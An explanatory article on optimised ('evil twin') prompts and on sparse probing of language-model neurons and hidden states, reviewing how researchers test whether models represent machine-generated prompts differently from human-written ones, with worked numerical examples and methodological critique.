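# Sparse probing of optimised and natural prompts in language models

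## What are optimised prompts, and what would it mean to represent them differently?

A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it starts from is its prompt. People usually write prompts as ordinary sentences. Since about 2019 researchers have also used search algorithms to produce them: the algorithm tries out strings of text and keeps whichever ones bring the model's output closest to some target. The strings that come out of such a search are optimised prompts, and most of them read as gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, give this natural prompt among their examples:

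`Construct a web address for a book recommendation website.`

They pair it with an optimised prompt that Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, continues in much the same way:

`onas books auored A gateway URL:** EzAzureongeOm orn Yorker OKnote?).`

The gibberish string is the sentence's *evil twin*. A reader can pick out "books" and "URL", but no person would write the rest, and the model's training data is unlikely to contain anything like it. Researchers have therefore asked whether the model represents such a string differently from a sentence. Their main tool is the sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the prompt from a few of the model's activations. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, trained classifiers on prompts for looking up facts, and Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained sparse probes on twin pairs like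 the one above.

### The parts of a model that matter here

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The OPT models that Kervadec and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of 50,265. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector h at one position after layer ℓ is

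h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the *hidden state*, also known as the residual stream.

An *MLP neuron* is one entry in a list of numbers that the model computes inside the feed-forward block. The model multiplies the block's input by a matrix to get this longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original width. In a small model that Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained on children's stories, every hidden state has 512 coordinates and every layer has 2,048 neurons, so "number 300 in layer 4" could mean either a hidden-state coordinate or an unrelated neuron. Kervadec and colleagues compared neurons, while Melamed, McCabe and Huang probed hidden states.

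After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, called the *next-token distribution*. The probability of a longer continuation d after a prompt p, written P(d | p), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum. Because the model predicts the first token of the reply from the hidden state at the prompt's last position, that position is a natural place to probe.

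### How a search finds a prompt

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which means repeatedly calculating which small change to each number in the network would lower the error, then making that change. This doesn't work for tokens, because there is no token one per cent of the way from "book" to "URL". Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

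AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets around this by using the gradient at each position to estimate roughly how much the error would fall if another token stood there. The algorithm shortlists the most promising substitutes, runs the model on them to measure the true error, and keeps a swap if it lowers it. Kervadec and colleagues used AutoPrompt to find prompts that make a model name the continent a place belongs to. For OPT-1.3b, the template `[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]`, with the place at X and the answer at Y, worked better than `[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]`, even though it names one continent and was meant for places on all of them. AutoPrompt rewards correct answers over a whole task, not imitation of a particular sentence, so its products are optimised prompts but not evil twins.

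Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, is a closely related algorithm that produced most of the evil twins in this literature. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used it for a harmless task, making Pythia-6.9B produce a given sentence of encyclopaedia-style text. They fixed the prompt at ten tokens. In each round they used gradients to shortlist 256 substitutes for every position, drew 256 candidate swaps at random from the shortlists, ran the model on all of them, and kept the one with the lowest error. They allowed up to 50 rounds, so they tested at most 12,800 of the 10⁴⁷ possible prompts. They discarded every prompt that failed to reproduce the target continuation exactly, which left 208.

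OptiPrompt, from Zhong and colleagues in 2021, avoids the problem of discrete tokens by feeding the model a short sequence of vectors in place of token embeddings and adjusting them by ordinary gradient descent. Kervadec and colleagues used five vectors per task. The result is a *soft prompt*, and its vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary. Wen, Jain and colleagues note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that soft prompts are hard to edit, reuse on another model or type into a text box. *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation* (2026) uses gradient descent to find prompts made of tokens. Its method treats the model as a function of probability distributions over tokens, which makes gradient descent possible, and finds prompts of 10 and 80 tokens for 20-token targets.

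### The evil-twin objective

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, coined the name and gave it a precise meaning. They treat a prompt as a distribution over everything the model might write after it. Two prompts then do the same job to the extent that their distributions agree, and the measure of disagreement is the KL divergence. For a natural prompt p and a candidate twin q, it is the expected value of

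log P(d | p) − log P(d | q)

when the continuation d comes from the model's own output after p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so the researchers draw a sample d₁, …, dₙ from the model after the natural prompt and compute

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ( log P(dᵢ | p) − log P(dᵢ | q) )

Here is a made-up case small enough to do by hand. Suppose the natural prompt leads to a single word, and two candidate twins give these probabilities:

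| Continuation | Natural prompt | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stars" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "gas" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Five samples from the natural prompt give "stars" four times and "gas" once. For candidate A, each "stars" contributes log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and the "gas" contributes log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916, so the average is (4 × 0.470 − 0.916)/5 = 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For candidate B, each "stars" contributes log(0.8/0.7) = 0.134 and the "gas" contributes log(0.2/0.2) = 0, so the average is 0.107 nats. B's average is lower, so it is the better twin, even though it sometimes produces a word that the natural prompt never does.

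The term log P(dᵢ | p) does not depend on the candidate q, so the search can ignore it and look for the q that makes the sampled continuations most probable. This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood problem, and the search needs only the natural prompt's outputs, not its text. Melamed and colleagues use GCG to optimise this objective.

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the KL figure grows with the length of the continuations. A shortfall of 0.107 nats per token comes to 4.3 nats over a 40-token reply. A score of 4 nats is therefore a close match for 100-token replies but a poor one for five-token replies, which makes it risky to compare experiments with different reply lengths. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead require their twins to reproduce one specific continuation word for word, regardless of the rest of the distribution. These continuations average 8.4 tokens and are capped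 at 25.

### What the original study found

For their main test, Melamed and colleagues took 100 random instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and sampled 100 continuations of each from Vicuna-7B, a chat model. They compared several ways of recovering a prompt from the continuations. One was to show GPT-4 the continuations and ask what prompt could have produced them. GCG starting from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4, with a lower KL divergence on 54% of the prompts. When GCG started from GPT-4's suggestion, it beat GPT-4 on 92%.

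For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This reads as a good paraphrase to a human, but its KL divergence was 16.3 nats. The evil twin, a garbled string containing "Produ", "cation of" and "stars efect", scored 4.4 nats. In terms of probability, a typical continuation of the original is about 80 times less probable after the twin and about 12 million times less probable after the paraphrase. The twin is therefore much closer to the original than the paraphrase is, but not equivalent to it.

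Two details of these results matter for training a probe on such prompts. First, many of the best twins are only partly gibberish, because the search started from a readable sentence and left parts of it unchanged. For "Calculate 7 times 5.", it left all of GPT-4's suggestion, "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5.", unchanged. Second, the twins don't need exotic characters. When the researchers limited the search to common English tokens, the twins matched the originals about as well and were still unreadable. A penalty on unnatural word sequences made the match somewhat worse.

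The most surprising finding was that the twins transferred to other models. The researchers gave the 100 twins they had found on Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including commercial ones of the time, and had GPT-4 grade from 1 to 3 how faithfully each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro earned the top grade on 75 of the 100, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, the only result below half. Vicuna-7B earned it on 71, so 29 twins fell short even on the model used to find them. Gemini Pro's score therefore seems to owe more to a strong model's ability to interpret garbled instructions than to exceptional transfer, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

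Twins transferred between models in the Pythia family, which differ only in size, but they matched less closely than the target model's own twins. Twins found on the 70-million-parameter model scored 28.5 nats on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 19.7 for the larger model's own twins. Twins found on the larger model scored 18.0 on the smaller one, compared with 13.3 for the smaller model's own. All of these are much looser matches than the Vicuna examples, and all came from searches with an arbitrary starting point.

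Melamed and colleagues also tried replacing and shuffling tokens in the prompts. Replacing tokens hurt the twins more than it hurt the natural prompts in every model family they tried, which suggests that the odd-looking tokens contribute to the twins' effect. Whether the twins still worked after shuffling depended on the family.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a model "represents optimised prompts differently" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence. Someone might make this claim after a probe reads a few activation values and correctly predicts which prompts are optimised, among prompts it was not trained on.

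The weakest reading is that a probe can predict prompt type from the activations. The evidence for this is the probe's accuracy on unseen prompts, which is unsurprising on its own because hidden states are computed from tokens, so different tokens give different hidden states. If a model were asked the same question in English and in French, one would expect a probe to tell the languages apart, however similar the answers. The hidden states of OPT-1.3b also have 2,048 coordinates, enough for an unrestricted linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 2,000 prompts, even a random one. Testing on unseen prompts addresses this overfitting, but a spell-checker could probably sort these prompts too, so high accuracy may reflect only surface differences in the text.

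A probe's success at separating optimised prompts from natural ones is more informative when simpler explanations have been ruled out. A probe restricted to a few values is less able to fit accidental differences between prompts. One that still works on a new task, or on the output of another search algorithm, cannot be relying on the quirks of its training prompts. The two prompts in an evil-twin pair lead to similar output, so a probe has less chance of succeeding by detecting what the model is about to write. Comparison groups matter most. Melamed, McCabe and Huang also trained probes to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts, and natural prompts from random ones. Gibberish that no search has optimised would be an especially informative test, because a probe that labels it "optimised" too is detecting gibberish rather than optimisation.

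A stronger claim is that the model has a *dedicated representation* of prompt type, meaning a direction or small set of units whose function is to mark a prompt as optimised. High probe accuracy is not enough to show this, because the probe may be using rare tokens or odd punctuation, which models are likely to track anyway. The evidence would have to show that the same units distinguish the prompt types across tasks and search methods, and that they still do so when token rarity, punctuation and similar features are held constant. Melamed, McCabe and Huang write that their probe results suggest "fundamental differences" in internal representation. The summary of the same work on George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* page is more cautious, describing the prompts as "internally separable" but reporting no support for a simple dedicated subspace that would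 by itself explain why they work.

The strongest claim is that the model *processes the two kinds of prompt by different mechanisms*. Kervadec and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that models have by luck developed "a distinct pathway to process unnatural language". A year later the same three researchers, now with Rakotonirina, looked at which tokens in an optimised prompt matter and concluded that such prompts "emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general". The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since different neurons can respond to different words while performing the same kind of computation. Probing can't decide between them because it only observes the model. That requires an intervention in which researchers switch off the parts of the model that supposedly handle optimised prompts and check whether its output on those prompts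 changes while its output on natural prompts stays the same.

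## How does a sparse probe work?

The standard method for sparse probing comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which looked for neurons that respond to recognisable properties of text, such as its language or whether a word is a verb. The paper tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It did not test for optimised prompts, but the procedure would be the same, with "optimised" as the label instead of "French".

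The probe itself is tiny. It multiplies each activation value aⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))), with at most k weights different from zero

Without the limit of k neurons, a sparse probe is ordinary logistic regression, and fitting it means finding the weights that make the training labels most probable. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron.

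Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of a language model makes a weighted sum suitable for reading its hidden state, even though the network is deep and nonlinear. Attention blocks and the final step that scores the tokens both take information from the hidden state through linear maps, so any property that passes through them must be recoverable by a weighted sum. They also trained a small network with a nonlinear final step on modular division. In some runs, the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. The argument covers only properties that the model reads out linearly, so it justifies trying a linear probe first but doesn't guarantee that the probe will find everything.

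### The procedure

Probing starts with labelled examples, and the choice of negatives largely determines what the probe finds. If the positives are politicians' names and the negatives are random words, the probe may pick a neuron that responds to any person's name. For two-word phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used harder negatives. They took 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase as positives, and as negatives 4,000 ending in "social" plus another word and 4,000 ending in another word plus "security".

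Next, the researcher runs the model on every example and saves the activations. Gurnee and colleagues saved the activations of MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to be meaningful by itself. An example has many tokens, but the probe needs one vector. For the phrases, they used the activations at the last token. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens. Averaging loses some detail, so a neuron that fires only on French nouns can be mistaken for one that detects French, because it also has a high average on French text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) probed the last token in all 113 of its main tasks.

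Then comes the ranking. The simplest score for neuron j is the gap between its average activation on the positive examples P and on the negative examples N:

sⱼ = | (1/|P|) Σ aᵢⱼ over i in P − (1/|N|) Σ aᵢⱼ over i in N |

Here aᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron j on example i. The outer bars take the absolute value of the difference, because a neuron that is less active on French text can separate the languages just as well as one that is more active on it. (The formula in the paper's appendix omits these bars, but the main text describes an absolute difference.) For example, a neuron that averages 0.2 on French and 1.4 on other languages scores 1.2, so it ranks above one that averages 1.0 on French and 0.1 on other languages, which scores 0.9.

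The researcher keeps the k neurons with the highest scores and fits a new logistic regression on those alone. The scores serve only to select the neurons, and the weights and threshold come from the new fit.

The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it or to rank the neurons. People sometimes forget to exclude the test examples from the ranking. Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons, none of them informative, and the researcher has 50 examples of each class. By chance alone, the top-ranked neuron will separate those 100 examples with roughly 64% accuracy. If the researcher ranks the neurons on all the data and only then sets some aside for testing, part of this chance result will carry over into the test score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids a similar leak when tuning its probes. It uses cross-validation, in which each part of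 the training data is held out in turn, and repeats the selection each time on the remaining parts.

Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. In the language data of Gurnee and colleagues only about 11% of the examples are positive, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 89% accurate. They report the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that it catches:

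F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe that always answers "no" scores zero.

Finally, the researcher repeats these steps for each layer and for a range of values of k. Gurnee and colleagues report the highest test score across layers, which slightly inflates the result because they used the test data to choose the layer.

### What the curve of accuracy against k reveals

A probe with access to every neuron shows whether the neurons carry the information, and reducing k, the number of neurons it can use, shows how concentrated that information is. With k = 1, suppose the neuron's values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) in each class, with the same spread, and the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, so the probe errs only when a value falls more than d/2 standard deviations from its class average towards the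 other class. Its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Now take several neurons with independent noise and gaps d₁, d₂ and so on. The best probe weights each neuron by its gap. In the weighted sum, the class averages lie Σdⱼ² apart and the noise has a standard deviation of √Σdⱼ², so the sum behaves like one neuron with a gap of √Σdⱼ². If the two classes are equally common, then

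best accuracy = Φ( ½ √(d₁² + d₂² + …) )

This is a special case of a formula for Gaussian classes that Fan, Feng and Tong (2010) start from in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*.

Consider three made-up layers. Layer A has one neuron with a gap of 4. Layer B has sixteen neurons with a gap of 1 each. Layer C has one neuron with a gap of 3 and seven with a gap of 1. All their other neurons are useless. The squared gaps add up to 16 in every layer, so an unrestricted probe can reach Φ(2), about 98%, in each. With small k the layers look very different:

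| k | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 69% | 93% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| 8 | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The 98% figure alone does not distinguish a layer where one neuron is enough for the probe from a layer where no neuron stands out.

Real curves vary about as much. Single neurons were enough to identify a passage's language. But when Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that mark a factual statement as false, sparse probes did badly. Accuracy kept climbing until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspected that even this probe was detecting a general response to unexpected words rather than neurons specific to falsehood.

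Different arrangements of neurons can produce the same curve. If layer A contained sixteen exact copies of its good neuron, its curve would look the same, since the copies add nothing once the probe has one of them. A slow climb like layer B's could come from superposition, or the property could be a compound of simpler ones. A probe for "living female footballer" might need three neurons because the model has one for "living", one for "female" and one for football.

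The formula also assumes that the researcher knows the gaps. In practice, the researcher must estimate them from the examples, and every useless neuron adds some estimation error. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proved that this accumulated error can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. For example, if layer A has 2,047 useless neurons and there are only 20 training examples per class, a classifier that weights every neuron by its estimated gap gets about 70% right, compared with 98% for the good neuron alone. A real curve can therefore fall as k grows, and a sparse probe can beat a full one when data are scarce.

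### Choosing the neurons

If the noise in each neuron is independent, ranking neurons by their standardised gaps gives the best set of k. Real neurons are correlated, so the ranking can go badly wrong. Fan and colleagues work out the case of two inputs. Suppose neuron A has a gap of 2, which gives 84% accuracy by itself, and neuron B has the same average in both classes, so it is useless alone and comes last in the ranking. If the noise in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.9, the probe can use B's value to estimate most of the noise in A's and subtract it, which raises accuracy to 99%.

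A neuron's value depends on which others are in the set, so the only sure way to find the best set is to compare whole sets. A layer with 2,048 neurons has about 2 million pairs, 1.4 billion triples and 8 × 10²¹ sets of eight. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, note that the general problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and such a method could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

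Researchers therefore mostly use shortcuts. Mean difference, the score described above, needs the least computation, but it ignores both correlation and spread. It ranks a neuron with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 above one with a gap of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, although the first gives 60% accuracy and the second 99.9%. Dividing the gap by the spread fixes this, but in tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a score that accounted for spread did almost exactly as well as the raw difference.

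Mutual information measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike mean difference, it can identify a neuron whose value is moderate on French text and either very low or very high on all other text. A linear probe can make little use of that neuron, though, because no single threshold separates the moderate values from both extremes.

With an L1 penalty, the researcher fits the probe on all the neurons at once, adding λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the error being minimised. If λ is large enough, most weights become exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. However, in simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, the L1 penalty found all the relevant inputs but also kept irrelevant ones, even with plenty of data. On gene-expression data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, it selected 171 genes, while their exact method reached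 similar accuracy with 50 or fewer.

Adaptive thresholding starts from a large set of neurons, fits a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and fits again. One run produces a probe for each k as the set shrinks, so Gurnee and colleagues used it to draw their curves from k = 256 to k = 1.

Optimal sparse probing applies the exact method of Bertsimas and colleagues. The algorithm finds the lowest error that one set of k neurons can achieve and uses the result to calculate a lower limit on the error of every other set. It then tests the set with the lowest limit, uses that result to calculate further limits, and repeats this until no untested set could beat the best one so far. This can prove that a set is optimal without testing every set, but it may take a long time.

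Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods, averaging over models and properties. They left adaptive thresholding out of this comparison.

| Method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

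Mean difference does remarkably well given how little computation it needs. The comparison favours it, though, because Gurnee and colleagues first used mean difference to shortlist 1,024 neurons per layer, and only 50 for optimal sparse probing. A neuron like B in the example above would probably not have made the shortlist. The "optimal" method also scores lower than the L1 penalty at k = 8, which is possible because it had only those 50 candidates and a time limit of one minute. Eight randomly chosen neurons reach an F1 of 0.755, so a sparse probe's score means little without a random baseline to compare it with.

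A good score can also come from a strong classifier working with a poor choice of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this on grammatical properties in nine languages. In some cases, a classifier given the worst-ranked neurons first beat a different classifier given the best-ranked neurons first. Gurnee and colleagues separated the effect of the classifier from the effect of neuron choice by fitting the same kind of logistic regression after every selection method.

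### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues used European Parliament proceedings in nine languages to look for neurons that detect a language. They averaged each neuron's activation over each passage and fitted probes to the averages. A probe using a single neuron could identify French. That result alone doesn't show what the neuron responds to, since the probe could have relied on a topic or style correlated with French in these documents.

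They therefore recorded the neuron's activation on every token. This ruled out the possibility that it fires only on French nouns, which the averages could not do. The neuron fired on French text and very little else, with exceptions such as French names in other languages. Checking activations on a wider range of text can completely change how a neuron is interpreted. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

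In the last step, ablation, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron at zero for every token and measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on other languages barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and presumably others serve much of the same function, although removing one neuron at a time cannot show that. Ablating neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people.

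*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar neuron for German through the training of the 70-million-parameter model. After training, the neuron separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97. It directly raises the probability of common German words and enables later neurons that complete common German word sequences. Fixing it at its average value on English text raises the loss on German text by more than 10%.

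The rest of the model came to depend on this neuron gradually, long after a probe could read it. By the 13th saved copy of the model, a probe on the neuron already had an F1 of 0.9, but at the 20th, ablating the neuron still raised the loss by only 0.4%. Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect.

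### Sparse probing since 2023

Some researchers still use sparse probes to find neurons. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty to find neurons associated with repetition or sycophancy, keeps every neuron with a positive weight, and adjusts those neurons to change the model's behaviour. It does not fix k, the number of neurons, in advance, so the penalty alone determines how many are selected.

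Sparse probes are more often used to evaluate other interpretability tools, especially sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the features match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should do well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* runs this test with 1, 20 and 100 features, chosen by mutual information. Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on their 113 tasks with features chosen by mean difference, and compared the results with simple probes on the raw activations. Average performance fell slightly when researchers could choose autoencoder probes as well as the simple ones, and the autoencoder probes didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced.

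Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, brought sparse probing back to neurons and compared them with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block using a dictionary of sparse features. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron averaged 0.883 across the 113 tasks, and a single transcoder feature averaged 0.843. Neurons also scored higher in the other models they tested, at every k they report.

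Shabalin and Piotrowski then repeated the test on 1,500 two-word phrases. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron separated the test examples with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, and eight neurons reached about 0.98 or higher. But when the researchers looked up the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly, it contained the target phrase for none of the 1,500. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder's features contained the target phrase 75.6% of the time.

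## Can a probe recognise machine-generated prompts on tasks it has not seen?

Kervadec and colleagues published the first study of this question in December 2023. They used OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two open models from 2022 that were small for their time. In both models, sparse probes could tell human-written from machine-generated prompts at every layer, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. The researchers concluded that the models process the two kinds of prompt through separate pathways. Most of the support for that conclusion comes from their other measurements, which are less convincing than the probe result.

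### Three ways to ask for a fact

The tasks come from LAMA, a collection of facts for testing what language models know. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lavoisier Island", "continent" and "Antarctica". Kervadec and colleagues started from 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, and treated each relation as a separate task. A prompt is a template with the subject filled in, and the model answers correctly if it gives the right object the highest probability. The researchers chose fact retrieval because a template has to carry some meaning to work. A template for continents must somehow indicate geography, while a template for translation might only need to name the task.

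Most of the human-written templates are paraphrases from an existing collection. AutoPrompt produced templates made of tokens, and OptiPrompt produced soft prompts. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times per task with different random seeds, using facts outside the test set. They fixed the prompt length at five tokens or vectors, the average length of a human template.

They then kept only the tasks on which each of the three methods had at least one template with more than 10% accuracy. This left 21 tasks for OPT-350m and 24 for OPT-1.3b, with about six human templates per task and eight to ten of each machine-generated type. The results therefore don't cover tasks on which any of the methods failed.

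| Model and measure | Human | AutoPrompt | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m: accuracy | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| OPT-350m: perplexity | 600 | 40,900 | – |
| OPT-350m: output entropy | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| OPT-350m: attention spread | 34.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| OPT-1.3b: accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| OPT-1.3b: perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| OPT-1.3b: output entropy | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
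| OPT-1.3b: attention spread | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing between at each step of the prompt. OPT-350m predicted the AutoPrompt templates little better than if it had guessed evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of 50,265. Soft prompts contain no tokens, so they have no obvious perplexity.

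Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. It is lower for the machine-generated prompts, so the model answers them with more confidence. The model also answers them more accurately, so Kervadec and colleagues describe it as better calibrated on these prompts. They acknowledge, however, that they did not check whether the confident answers were the correct ones.

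Some of that confidence and accuracy may come from optimised prompts learning which answers are common. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this possibility with BERT, an older language model. In LAMA, 72% of the "continent" answers are Antarctica, which may be why the word appears in the AutoPrompt template for continents that Kervadec and colleagues give as an example. Zhong and colleagues split the facts into those that a classifier could guess from the prompts' training data and those that it could not. On the guessable facts, AutoPrompt scored 68.2% and human templates 41.5%. On the rest, AutoPrompt's lead almost disappeared, as it scored 26.7% and human templates 24.3%. OptiPrompt kept more of its lead, scoring 33.0% on those facts.

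Kervadec and colleagues repeated both searches on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The AutoPrompt templates scored 0% in nearly all cases, and the soft prompts could at best produce a task's most common answer. Optimised prompts therefore need a trained model to work well, but these results don't show how much of their lead on the trained model comes from favouring common answers.

Attention spread is the smallest share of attention values that together account for 90% of the total. The researchers report that attention falls on fewer tokens when the prompt is machine-generated. The results for OPT-350m are consistent with this. On OPT-1.3b, the average spreads for the two prompt types are within about two percentage points of each other, while individual templates of each type range from below 20% to above 70%.

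### The probes and their accuracy

Kervadec and colleagues trained their probes on MLP neurons, one layer at a time. They call these "knowledge neurons", after a theory that models store facts in their MLP blocks. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) challenges the theory and argues that researchers need to look beyond MLP weights to attention and the structure of the layers. The probe results don't depend on this dispute, because a probe can use a neuron's value whether or not the neuron stores a fact.

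Each probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained to separate two of the three prompt types. The researchers created examples by filling each template with ten random subjects, then split the data by task. For OPT-1.3b, they made four groups of six tasks, and trained on 18 tasks and tested on the remaining group, rotating through all four. For OPT-350m, each test group had five or six of the 21 tasks. They repeated every split with five random seeds, which gave 20 runs per layer for each pair of prompt types. They balanced the test examples so that guessing would score 50%.

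Accuracy was well above 50% for every pair at every layer, and typically very high. Kervadec and colleagues published the accuracies only as plots, so an exact comparison with later studies isn't possible.

Soft prompts were the easiest to recognise. The probes generally separated soft prompts from AutoPrompt templates more easily than they separated AutoPrompt templates from human ones. If the models had a single signal for unnatural input, one might expect the two machine-generated types to be the hardest pair to separate.

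The L1 penalty set an average of 99.5% of the probe weights to zero for OPT-350m and 99.6% for OPT-1.3b. Each layer has 4,096 neurons in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger one, according to their configuration files (*config.json*) on Hugging Face. The average probe therefore used about 20 neurons in OPT-350m and about 33 in OPT-1.3b.

The number of neurons used varied widely around those averages. The standard deviation for OPT-1.3b is 0.4 percentage points, or another 33 neurons, so some probes must have used far more than the average. The averages also combine all three pairs of prompt types. Separating AutoPrompt templates from human ones was the hardest, and it may have taken more neurons than the easy comparisons with soft prompts.

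The researchers fixed the penalty strength in advance and did not vary the number of neurons, k, so they could not show how accuracy changes with k. They also did not compare the selected neurons with randomly chosen ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that random neurons can do surprisingly well on other properties, so it is unclear how much the accuracy depended on these particular 20 or 33 neurons.

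### What unseen tasks rule out

A random split of the examples would have made the test much too easy. The ten prompts made from one template differ only in their subject, so almost every test prompt would have had near-copies in the training data. By the averages above, a probe separating human from AutoPrompt prompts on OPT-1.3b had about 2,700 training examples from only about 270 templates.

A probe could also have memorised the vocabulary of particular topics. For example, it might have learned that "Antarctica" straight after the name of a place indicates a machine-generated prompt. That rule could work well for the continent task but would be useless for recognising prompts about who manufactures a car. Because Kervadec and colleagues tested on different tasks, their probes must have detected something that the prompts share across topics.

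The features that machine-generated prompts share across tasks could still come from how the researchers made them. The training and test prompts came from the same algorithms with the same settings, and the human templates came from the same collection. Every machine-generated template has five tokens or vectors, while human templates vary in length. Human templates also have ordinary grammar, and many presumably end in a word like "of" or "in". If the probe was applied to the last token before the answer, recognising a few such words might have been enough to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Kervadec and colleagues do not specify which token position they used, or whether they averaged over several. The probe could also have relied on rare tokens in the machine-generated prompts.

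If the researchers used the same ten random seeds for every task, soft prompts for different tasks would have started from the same random vectors. The probe could also have detected traces of those vectors that remained after optimisation.

A probe could also be using information about the model's upcoming output. Zhong and colleagues found that both algorithms tend to produce prompts that make BERT give the most common answer too often. If the same happens with OPT, a probe could succeed, at least in the later layers, by detecting that the model is about to give a confident answer. The three prompt types differ in accuracy and confidence, and Kervadec and colleagues did not match them on either.

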